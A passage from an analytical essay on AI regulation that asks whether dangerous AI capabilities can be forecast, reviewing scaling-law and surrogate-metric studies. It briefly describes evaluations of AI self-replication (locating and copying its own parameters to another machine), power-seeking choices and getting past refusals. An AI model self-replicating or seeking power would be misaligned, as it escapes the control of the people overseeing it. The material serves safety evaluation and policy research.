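One argument is that discontinuous measures are often the ones that matter. People judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes, and a solution to a maths problem by whether the answer is exactly right. Wei made the same point in the blog post that the appendix cites. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it isn't clear why 37 should earn partial credit or how much. Applied to regulation, the argument is that the public suffers from what a model succeeds in doing, so regulators care only indirectly about a curve of near-successes.

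On its own, this doesn't answer the argument for waiting. CSET points out that the Stanford researchers never denied the practical importance of all-or-nothing measures. They claimed that a continuous measure could help predict results on them.

The appendix's argument therefore depends on its other reason, that nobody may know beforehand which continuous measure to follow. Anderljung and colleagues ask what makes one wrong answer in mathematics "less wrong" than another. Suppose the problem is 12 ÷ 3. One model answers 5, and another multiplies by mistake and answers 36. The first is numerically closer to 4, but the second may have understood everything except which operation to use. A forecaster who tracks numerical distance and one who tracks wrong operations would rank the two models differently, and could predict different dates for the first reliably correct answers. Until a model succeeds,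 they have no obvious way to tell which forecaster is right.

Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, explains the difficulty with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can predict success because they know to measure height. Many real tasks, Barak argues, have several parts that must all go right, and people may not know how to break such a task into predictable parts until someone has solved it. So a developer who can precisely forecast a new model's loss may still be unable to say which tasks the model will solve that one trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

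Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper does not explain which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had raised the problem in a separate debate about how fast AI would advance. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which metric to plot.

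This objection can be tested by checking whether a smooth surrogate lets researchers predict a more important all-or-nothing score. Wei wrote that such a surrogate would be "very significant", but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one existed. Researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but they could not predict other behaviours even from models trained with half as much. Later forecasting work has made results on some benchmarks easier to predict. Anderljung and colleagues would welcome this, since their appendix calls for better prediction to help target policy more accurately.

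A further reply, not made in the appendix, is that the crossing point may stay uncertain even with the right measure and a smooth trend. If a surrogate score stands at 50 and rises by 2 points a month, and experts disagree about whether the danger begins at 60 or 80, it could be 5 months away or 15, even though nobody disputes the trend. Wei came close to this point when he observed that researchers might learn from a smooth surrogate that an ability will eventually arrive, but that hardly anyone had studied how accurately they could predict when. The blog post *There is no IQ for AI* traces most disagreement about AI regulation to the difficulty of forecasting how dangerous future systems will be. It also questions the common assumption that AI will reach predictable thresholds of intelligence.

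Several recent works still treat unpredictability as a reason for concern, though they don't all use the word in the same sense. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it means that experts keep underestimating the pace of progress. One of the paper's examples is FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release in November 2024. Progress can surprise experts in this way even if scaling curves are smooth, because a company may release a much stronger model sooner than they expected. Such surprises still matter to governments, which according to the same paper tend to assume that advances will be gradual and predictable.

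*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares new abilities to phase transitions such as water freezing. This comparison alone does little to answer the Stanford paper, which disputes whether the transitions are real. The 2025 paper also observes, more usefully, that models gain abilities after training when they use more computing power to answer a question. A trend fitted to model size leaves out these gains and those from step-by-step prompting, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example of a sudden leap. They conclude that researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make such leaps easier to forecast.

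These replies work better against the strong version of the argument for waiting than against the weak one. They give reasons to doubt that warning will be reliable, but none shows that surprise is as likely as it seemed before 2023. A reader could accept them all and still think people concluded more from the original jumps than they should have.

### Rules for a danger that people can foresee

Some people would want regulation even if every AI ability emerged predictably. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, accuses AI "doomers" of misrepresenting the technology and its risks. Yet it calls for independent experts to track and test the more capable AI systems and decide whether to approve them, and it favours clear government standards with procedures that keep costs down. It places AI in a line of inventions that includes railways, aviation,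 nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. The case for inspecting aeroplanes did not depend on expecting them to gain new abilities suddenly.

Those precedents are less useful for deciding when to regulate, because they could be cited for either waiting or precaution. The United States began to license aircraft and pilots federally in 1926, more than twenty years after the first powered flight and after many crashes. Scientists, and then the government, adopted safety guidelines for recombinant DNA in the mid-1970s, before the technique had done any known harm.

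Two of the three problems that Anderljung and colleagues describe, the difficulty of making a released model safe and the speed at which models spread, also do not depend on abilities appearing unexpectedly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of LLaMA, a language model. Within a week users had posted them on several public websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Meta could not have recovered the copies even if it had predicted LLaMA's abilities perfectly.

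However, a forecast that showed a dangerous ability might have changed Meta's decision to share the model. Anderljung and colleagues say that unexpected capabilities make the other problems worse, because a developer has to guard against harms it doesn't know about. If the Stanford finding makes abilities easier to foresee, it eases those problems but does not remove them.

One can also argue that predictability strengthens the case for rules. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote up the debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, reasoned that a group that reached transformative AI suddenly would control the process and could bypass the usual lobbying of governments. He concluded that the more slowly people expect AI to take off, the more they should work on building "the capacity to steer government and corporate policy". He was writing about the pace of AI as a whole,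 whereas the metric debate concerns the curve for a single ability. But his reasoning partly carries over, since a government can do more about a danger that leaves it time to act.

The argument also has a moral version, although no writer discussed here defends it in this form. A government that knows a danger is coming has less excuse for failing to prepare. Negligence law is similar, in that people generally owe a duty of care only against harms they could reasonably have foreseen. On this view, if Schaeffer is right that we should see AGI coming, governments could no longer defend inaction with the common claim that nobody could have known.

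The earlier calculation can include this position if it drops the assumption that a warning always leaves enough time. Let r be the chance that a government gets a warning but puts its rules in force too late. Waiting is then the cheaper choice only when

[q + (1 − q) × r] × H < c

With q at 5%, H at 100 and c at 10, waiting looked better than adopting rules early. If r is 20%, the expected loss from waiting rises from 5 to 24, which is more than c, so early rules are again justified. The metric finding affects the estimate of q but has little to do with how long governments take to write laws, hire inspectors or agree on standards. Anderljung and colleagues give that delay as their reason for starting immediately, even though they are unsure which rules would be best.

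An advocate of waiting can reply that a forecast justifies preparation now and restrictions later. A government could hire experts, draft standards and require reports, then tighten the rules when measurements justify it. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the strong version of the argument for waiting, because a legal duty to report is itself an early rule. Ng's confidence could also support early rules, because it depends on continued testing and monitoring, which companies can neglect if nobody requires them. Ng did not propose making either compulsory, but someone who shares his expectations could have good reason to.

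### Questions that evidence can bear on

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact, on which further evidence could move people from one position to another.

1. *Can forecasters choose the right measure before an ability exists?* The argument for waiting needs them to do so for dangerous abilities as well as for arithmetic. Predictions recorded before a developer trains the larger model are much better evidence than curves fitted afterwards.
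2. *Does a partly capable model do partial harm?* If so, minor incidents should come before major ones and serve as a warning in their own right. If harm begins only once a model can complete a whole task, a government may see nothing in the world to react to, however smooth the curve.
3. *How closely can anyone date the crossing point, and does the warning time exceed the response time?* The answer depends partly on the record of past forecasts and partly on how quickly institutions have acted before.
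4. *Who sees the warning?* Developers can test their models before anyone outside the company has access to them. A trend that is obvious to them gives a government no time to prepare unless they disclose it or outsiders can measure it too.
5. *Which early rules depend on surprise, and what does each one cost?* People who disagree about licences to train a model may agree about reporting, because a rule that costs little can be worth having even when surprise is unlikely.

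## Whether anyone knows in advance what to measure

A surrogate measure is a smoothly changing quantity that stands in for a capability scored all-or-nothing. The Stanford researchers found one for arithmetic in 2023 by rescoring answers they already had. Forecasters have a harder job because they must choose the measure while every existing model still fails at the task, then use its trend to predict the score that matters. Many quantities rise smoothly with scale, but most are little help in predicting when models will begin to succeed.

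Researchers have now made enough of these predictions to judge how well they work. Researchers have had real success predicting performance on ordinary benchmarks, in one recent case from models that scored near zero, but have shown much less success with dangerous capabilities.

### Ranking wrong answers

Anderljung and colleagues asked what makes one wrong answer "less wrong" than another. Suppose two models are asked for 12 × 13, and one answers 155 and the other 25. The correct answer is 156, so the first model does better if answers are scored by numerical distance. The second does better if models get credit for correctly adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing the two numbers, because 25 is 12 + 13 and none of those operations gives 155.

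The choice of metric affects the forecast. Suppose that models in one family answer 25 to 12 × 13 until the family reaches a size at which it can tell × from +, and then answer 156. The numerical distance from the correct answer stays at 131 and then drops to 0, which is as sudden as the jump under exact match. Another family's answers move from 140 to 150 to 155, so it looks close to solving the problem, but it may only be getting better at guessing.

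Van Adrichem and colleagues, whose work on half-hidden solutions came up earlier, encountered this problem in practice. They ranked seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. They used two standard measures: the average share of attempts that succeeded, and the share of questions that a model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 when each model had 5 attempts and only 0.05 when it had 50. The researchers also ranked the models by their loss on correct worked solutions, a continuous measure of the kind that made the 2023 jumps disappear. That ranking matched the models' true order no better than chance. Any measure would have had trouble separating seven models so close in ability, but a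 forecaster may have only weak and nearly equal models to work with before a capability appears.

Barak's objection, that people may be unable to split a complex task into predictable parts until someone has solved it, applies even to small puzzles. *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes an experiment in which Barak and five co-authors trained networks to judge whether certain positions in a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. The error barely moved for a long time and then dropped abruptly, while the weight that the network gave to the relevant positions grew gradually. That weight is an excellent surrogate measure of progress, but to plot it the researchers had to know the solution to the puzzle, namely which positions were relevant.

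### Why a smooth probability can give an erratic score

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why forecasts of benchmark scores so often go wrong when loss is so regular, a question the 2023 paper left open. All three researchers from the 2023 paper worked on it, with six new colleagues. They tested five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. They used models of different sizes and copies saved at different points in training, which gave them a wide range of training computation.

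They then followed the calculation that turns a model's raw output into a score on a single question:

1. Start with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. Undo the logarithm to get the probability that the model would write the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
3. Divide this by the total probability of all the options offered, to get the correct answer's share among the options.
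4. Award a point if the correct answer has the largest share.

At each step, they measured how closely the score on each question rose with training computation. A correlation of 1 means every increase in computation improved the score, and 0 means the two were unrelated. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step changed nothing, because undoing a logarithm leaves the models in the same order. The third step reduced the share to about 40%, and awarding points lowered it again. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

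Performance becomes harder to predict at the third step, where the wrong answers enter the calculation. On a question with two options, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one 0.0005, so the correct answer has two thirds of the total. A larger model might give the correct answer 0.004 and the wrong one 0.008. The probability of the correct answer has quadrupled, as a scaling law might predict, but its share has fallen to one third, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

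When a multiple-choice question has more than two options, the score also depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a four-option question on which the correct answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. Forecasting the 0.4 exactly would therefore not be enough to predict the result.

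The Brier score does not solve this. It removes the threshold at the fourth step but still uses the shares from the third, so the wrong answers affect it too. In the four-option example, the Brier score is 0.48 if the remaining probability is evenly spread and 0.72 if it all goes to one wrong option. On ARC Challenge, the Brier score followed training computation about as poorly as the shares did. The argument for waiting depends on forecasts, and a metric can remove a jump without making the score easier to forecast.

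These shifts also do not simply cancel out over a large test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either option was likely enough to be chosen over the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together, which gives some hope that this is possible. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether anyone could forecast it.

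Their study measured correlations among existing models and did not attempt a forecast. Its explanation also applies only to multiple choice, since a model writing a program or a proof does not choose from a short list of fixed alternatives. Later work suggests that the problem is less severe for whole benchmarks than for single questions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a study from Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained a large set of models the same way and compared their average scores. Loss, log-probability and the Brier score all tracked benchmark accuracy closely.

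### Forecasts from models that already succeed sometimes

The best-known forecast of an AI capability is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. OpenAI fitted a power law to the results of much smaller models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and extrapolated it to predict the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate. A program passes if it runs correctly on a set of tests. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the smaller models were trained with about a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

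This is strong evidence that some all-or-nothing scores are predictable far in advance, but it has limits. As Berti and colleagues point out, OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities. The smaller models could also already solve some of the problems, so OpenAI had a trend to extend. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale even though the average improved steadily.

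Krajewski and colleagues later carried out a similar test in the open, on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted this curve to each benchmark:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

C is the training computation, and A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjusted accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. If each tenfold increase in computation halves the left-hand side, scores rise from 25% to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. They fitted the curve to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on the GSM8K maths problems, was under 6.

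They also compared this direct method with a surrogate method, which first predicts the loss on the correct answers from computation and then predicts accuracy from that loss. The surrogate method often fitted the smaller models better, but its average errors on the larger ones were 4.4 to 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct method. A small error in the predicted loss became a larger error in the predicted accuracy, so a surrogate can make the forecast worse even when it closely follows the score.

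But the direct method needs existing scores to extrapolate from. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curve only to models that beat guessing by at least 5 points, because lower scores were too noisy. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which varies by task. Once models have begun to display a capability, the method can therefore show how quickly it will improve, but it can't give warning of a capability that no model displays yet.

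Another approach is to predict a model's scores while it is still in training. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2 points. The standard formula, which converts loss into accuracy, was off by 3.6 points even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. Such forecasts could help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but they would give a government very little warning because training would already be under way.

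### Forecasts from models that score near zero

When small models very rarely succeed, researchers can estimate their success rate by letting them try many more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each model attempt a problem until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times. If the first success comes on the 50,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 1 in 50,000. Unlike edit distance, this method measures the same thing as the original score, only more finely.

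One study trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict how well a model with 2.4 billion would write code. The forecast was a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. A second set of models, trained on different data, gave less precise results. On a task of guessing films from emoji, an often-cited example of emergence, the forecast was 0.31% and the true rate was 0.26%. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used for the forecast.

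The method worked less well on eight further tasks, in which models had to learn deliberately unusual patterns from a few examples. On five, performance improved faster and faster as the models grew, so a standard curve fitted to the small models would have underestimated the large ones. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts.

Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that compounding steps cannot explain this acceleration. If every step in a task follows the standard curve, the whole task improves more and more slowly relative to that curve, because the hardest step eventually limits its performance. They suggest that a model may have several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a mechanism that is useless in small models may improve faster than the others and become the dominant one.

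An invented example shows how badly this could mislead a forecaster. Suppose a model can solve a task by two methods, each of which follows the standard curve. For the first method, each tenfold increase in model size cuts the negative logarithm of the success rate by an eighth, from 8 to 7 to 6.1. For the second, each increase cuts it by nine tenths, from 2,000 to 200 to 20. A tester sees success rates of 0.03%, 0.09% and 0.2% at these three sizes, all due to the first method. Extending the trend gives about 0.5% and 0.9% for the next two sizes, but the models succeed 14% and then 82% of the time, because the negative logarithm for the second method has fallen to 2 and then 0.2. More precise testing of the small models would not have helped, because even at the third size the second method succeeds only about twice in a billion attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues admit that they tested their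 hypothesis only superficially. The danger for forecasters exists whenever a task can be solved in more than one way.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that extra training on a task (fine-tuning) made the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and that it appeared earlier when they used more examples. They measured this shift for different amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated back to models that see only the few examples in their prompt. They used this to predict the loss at which models will begin to do the task without extra training.

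The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks, using saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would rise above chance. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the correct loss. They could predict 4.3 times ahead in training computation on the MMLU exam and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice ahead on tests of common sense and grammar. Snell and colleagues said this fell far short of the thousandfold range of the GPT-4 forecast, and that high-stakes uses might need such a range. They also predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

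By late 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues had predicted scores on one benchmark, GSM8K, across a thousandfold increase in training computation, starting from models that scored almost nothing. They gave models varying amounts of help with each problem, fitted one formula to the effects of help and training computation, and used it to predict scores without help. In the most successful version, a second model that was given the worked solution influenced the choice of each word. The formula, fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low.

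Simpler kinds of help also worked on harder tests and other model families, though over shorter ranges. Across three benchmarks, the typical error fell from 21 to 4.3 points. The forecasts based on the second model depended on several training runs at each size. When the researchers used only one run for most sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. This fits the earlier evidence that identical training setups can produce models with different skills.

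| Forecast | Smaller models' performance | Extra training computation in the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on coding problems | Solved some problems | About 1,000 times | Followed the predicted trend |
| Hu, Liu and colleagues, coding and puzzles | Succeeded rarely | About 2.6 times | From nearly exact to about 19% too high |
| Snell and colleagues, four benchmarks | At or near chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Starting point within 0.1 in loss |
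| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | At least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times | Average error of 2 points |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | Near zero | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |

Surrogates of the kind Wei looked for in 2023 therefore now exist for several benchmarks. But researchers usually tested them on tasks that larger models were already known to do. Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which open models had already shown the jump, and the main results of van Adrichem and colleagues exclude cases in which every model scored zero. In a real forecast, nobody knows whether the ability will appear within the forecast range, so a government would also need to know how often a method predicts abilities that do not appear.

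### How often the trends hold

Published successes give little idea of how well a forecast would do on a randomly chosen task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related benchmark scores to loss. Only 18 (39%) closely followed a linear scaling law, meaning a straight line once the loss is suitably transformed. On the other 28, scores either fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

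The study shows that a forecaster who assumes a simple trend will often be wrong, and that it is hard to know beforehand which tasks will follow one. It does not show that 61% of abilities are unpredictable, because a sudden rise might follow a nonlinear curve, and methods such as hinting did not yet exist.

Seemingly minor choices also changed the trends. Loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When the researchers measured loss on web text, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on a test of answering questions in conversation, but when they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did. In another case, two research groups tested models on the same common-sense questions, but one offered fewer answer options and used a different setup. One group's scores followed a clean trend, while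 the other's rose and fell. A regulator relying on such a curve would have to know how the developer produced it.

Small models also need careful tuning before they can help predict how large ones will behave. In a later study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues varied the training settings of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see even the scaling law for loss. It became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. They are optimistic that careful tuning will make small experiments much more useful, but warn that small errors grow when the loss is extrapolated to larger models.

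Training methods can also change after someone has made a forecast. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from thousands of models to estimate the best score that developers could expect to reach with a given amount of initial training computation. They fitted the estimate to older models and checked it on newer ones. It held up well on four of six benchmarks. On hard maths problems, newer models kept exceeding the estimate without using more computation, and models that had received further training after the initial stage did far better than those that had not. The checks covered only amounts of computation that both older and newer models had used, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would predict the scores of larger models.

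### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

All the forecasts in the table concern ordinary skills such as maths, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. None of the studies in this section predicted a severely dangerous capability in a larger model and then checked the prediction against that model, though several come close.

Barez and colleagues report that researchers have posed the forecasting problem most explicitly for memorisation. A model that memorises its training text may reproduce private information, and one group has tried to predict memorisation from smaller models and from partly trained copies of the target model. The survey also describes forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power, but those forecasts concern how often an existing model will do something rare across a very large number of requests.

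In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, including Schaeffer and Koyejo, also study rare events in a single model. They use a limited number of attempts to predict what a model will do over a massive number, such as how likely someone is to get past its safeguards. Such predictions matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but they do not show what the next model will be able to do.

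*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to keep up with new models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) is concerned with uplift, meaning how much more harm people can do with a model's help than without it. Experiments with human participants can measure this, but they may take months, and by then developers have released newer models. The paper therefore proposes fitting a formula to past experiments:

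uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

The coefficients show how much each benchmark counts toward a particular kind of harm, and they may differ between biology and hacking. An evaluator who had the formula could estimate the uplift from a new model as soon as its benchmark scores were available. Estimating uplift before the model exists would also require forecasting those scores. A formula fitted to models that provide little uplift might fail for the first model that provides a lot.

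Barak's objection is weaker when experts know the steps of a dangerous task. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, into tasks such as finding its own files, retrieving the model's parameters, copying them to another machine and starting the copy. It then combines the success rates into an overall estimate. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at three steps and 10% of the time at the fourth, and the steps are independent, it will complete all four about 7% of the time. An evaluator would then know to watch the fourth step. People chose this surrogate measure by analysing the task, without waiting for a model to complete it. The estimate's accuracy depends on the list of steps, though, and a model that finds a way around the hardest one could succeed more often than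 estimated.

Adapting the benchmark methods to dangerous tasks would require more than new test questions. The method of Hu, Liu and colleagues needs an easy way to check up to 100,000 attempts at each problem. Running a program shows whether it works, but nobody can synthesise 100,000 proposed toxins to test them. Fine-tuning would mean deliberately training models to do the dangerous task. The hints used by van Adrichem and colleagues require correct worked solutions, which for a biological weapon would be dangerous to produce and store.

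Cyberattacks are a more promising case, because evaluators can build safe practice networks and record successful attacks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of such an attack and letting a weaker model finish it. They consider this especially worthwhile for safety tests but have not tried it there. They estimate that one attempt by a frontier model on the UK AI Security Institute's practice network costs about $3,000 to $5,000, so many attempts at several model sizes would be expensive, though a government or a large developer could afford them.

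### Capabilities nobody has listed

Every method so far begins with a named task. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, separates the question of whether a model of a certain size will have a particular ability from that of which abilities models could develop at all. A surrogate can help only with the first question, because an ability nobody has thought of has no test, worked solution or trend to plot.

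Language models have acquired many abilities that their developers did not set out to give them. *Emergent abilities and grokking* reports that OpenAI's first GPT model learned to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Researchers discovered this by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to "very positive" or "very negative" as the next words. Nobody could have forecast the model's score on this check before someone had thought of it.

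Nolfi explains such abilities as side effects of learning to predict text. Working out what a character in a story wants and knows helps predict what the character will say next, so a model trained to predict well may learn to do it. Nolfi also argues that a model trained only to predict human-written text should not develop abilities unknown to humans, because human abilities are enough to understand that text. If so, experts could in principle list every ability that might appear.

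Nolfi says that this limit does not rule out superhuman performance or undesirable behaviour. A list of everything people can do would also be far too long to test. He contrasts language models with systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and was not confined to human solutions. Developers now also use trial and error extensively to train language models, so his argument covers less of their training than it did in 2023.

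A forecast of a general measure such as loss doesn't by itself identify the abilities a model will have. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss perform about equally well. If so, a developer that forecasts its next model's loss can largely learn what the model will be able to do by testing a smaller model that has already reached that loss. If there is no such model, the developer has to train the new one and test it.

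Capabilities that evaluators don't test for may matter less to regulators than their number suggests, because tests already exist for the dangers that worry governments most: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. But a model can contribute to one of these dangers through a capability that the tests don't cover. For example, evaluators who track a model's ability to design a pathogen could miss its ability to persuade a laboratory worker to supply one.

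## Whether harm depends on crossing a threshold

A forecaster with a good surrogate measure still has to ask whether harm tracks that measure. If the public suffers only when a model succeeds completely, an ability that improves gradually could still become dangerous over a narrow range of improvement. Anderljung and colleagues relied on this point in their reply to the Stanford paper, but it holds for only some harms.

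Wei made the argument about ordinary tasks such as sums, and added that a benchmark should reward what people actually want because researchers train models to do whatever earns points. Applying this to harm requires a further premise, that an attack which nearly succeeds does almost no damage. That is true of a bomb that fails to explode, but a thief who plans to empty ten bank accounts and gets into seven still does substantial damage.

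The hurdle analogy in *Emergent abilities and grokking* shows why the rise is steep. Suppose an athlete's jumps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. An athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears a one-metre hurdle about 2% of the time, and one who averages 110 centimetres clears it about 98% of the time. If the jumps are more erratic, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the same 20-centimetre improvement raises the chance only from 31% to 69%. A fixed threshold therefore produces a sharp rise only when performance is fairly consistent.

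### Ten necessary steps

Many harmful projects depend on a series of steps more than on a single one. If a project has ten necessary steps that succeed independently and with equal probability, a success rate of 0.8 per step gives the whole project about an 11% chance. At 0.9 the chance is 35%, and at 0.95 it is 60%. Raising the rate per step from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, makes the project more than five times as likely to succeed.

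One objection is that this curve is steep but predictable. Anyone who knows the number of steps and how often a model completes each one can calculate the model's chance of finishing the project before any model has done so. Because the curve is steep, small errors in the step success rate produce large errors in the forecast. An evaluator who estimates step success at 0.85, when it could be anything from 0.8 to 0.9, can say only that the chance of finishing the project is between 11% and 35%. This is ordinary uncertainty, which better measurement of the steps would reduce.

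Evaluators face a harder problem because attackers can correct mistakes. If an attacker notices when a step has failed and can repeat it once, the success rate for each step rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and the chance of completing a ten-step project rises from 11% to 66%, even though the model hasn't improved. To forecast the danger, an evaluator would have to know both how capable the model is and which failed steps an attacker could detect and repeat.

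### Many attempts and many attackers

Attackers can also repeat the whole project. The table below shows what happens if someone makes twenty independent attempts.

| Success per step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of twenty succeeds | Expected successes in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 11% | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 35% | Over 99.9% | 7.0 |
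| 0.95 | 60% | Over 99.9% | 12.0 |

A model with an 11% success rate on a single try will succeed at least once in twenty tries about 90% of the time. To give an attacker an even chance with one try, the model has to succeed at each step with probability 0.93, but with twenty tries 0.71 is enough. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, the model becomes dangerous at a lower level of ability than its single-try score suggests.

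That calculation assumes that attempts are independent. An 11% average might instead mean that a model always succeeds against one target in nine and never against the other eight, in which case repeating an attack on the same target would not help. Attempts also cost money and may alert the defender.

The cost of finding an attack has become small in some cases. In one experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a frontier model could find a real route into other users' data for less than £150. The route required five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The number of possible attackers is also growing. AISI estimated that a recent open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the most capable models by four to seven months in its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models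 released earlier in 2025.

Repeated attempts look less alarming when each success does separate and limited damage. Total harm then follows the last column of the table, and a government would see a few successful attacks before it saw many. The column still rises quickly because it is the single-attempt chance multiplied by twenty. Adding more identical attackers increases total harm but does not make the rise more gradual.

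The threshold is less sharp when projects vary in length. Suppose that a third of harmful projects have three steps, a third have ten and a third have thirty. If each step succeeds with probability 0.5, about 4% of projects succeed, nearly all of them short. The overall success rate rises to 21% at 0.8, 37% at 0.9 and 56% at 0.95. Short projects begin to succeed while long ones still almost always fail, so minor incidents come before major ones. This is probably the best argument against the threshold reply, but it requires short and long projects to draw on the same skills. A wave of petty fraud, for example, would be weak evidence about whether models can help build a weapon.

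### Forecasting a rare success from a small sample

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that almost always refuses a dangerous request. A developer might test a thousand requests and see no failure, then release the model to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a request produced a harmful answer with the request's elicitation probability, which is how often it would produce one if someone sent it repeatedly.

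They had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful statement, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, they took the ten with the highest probabilities and extended the trend to much larger numbers. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, the method assumes that this quantity rises in a straight line with log n:

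−log(−log Q(n))

When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the average error was larger, at about a factor of 50, because some forecasts missed badly. A simpler statistical method was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more here because they could lead a developer to release a model that is less safe than it seems.

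Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when each request is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance that at least one will do so is about 86%. They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable option in a multiple-choice question under any of them. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

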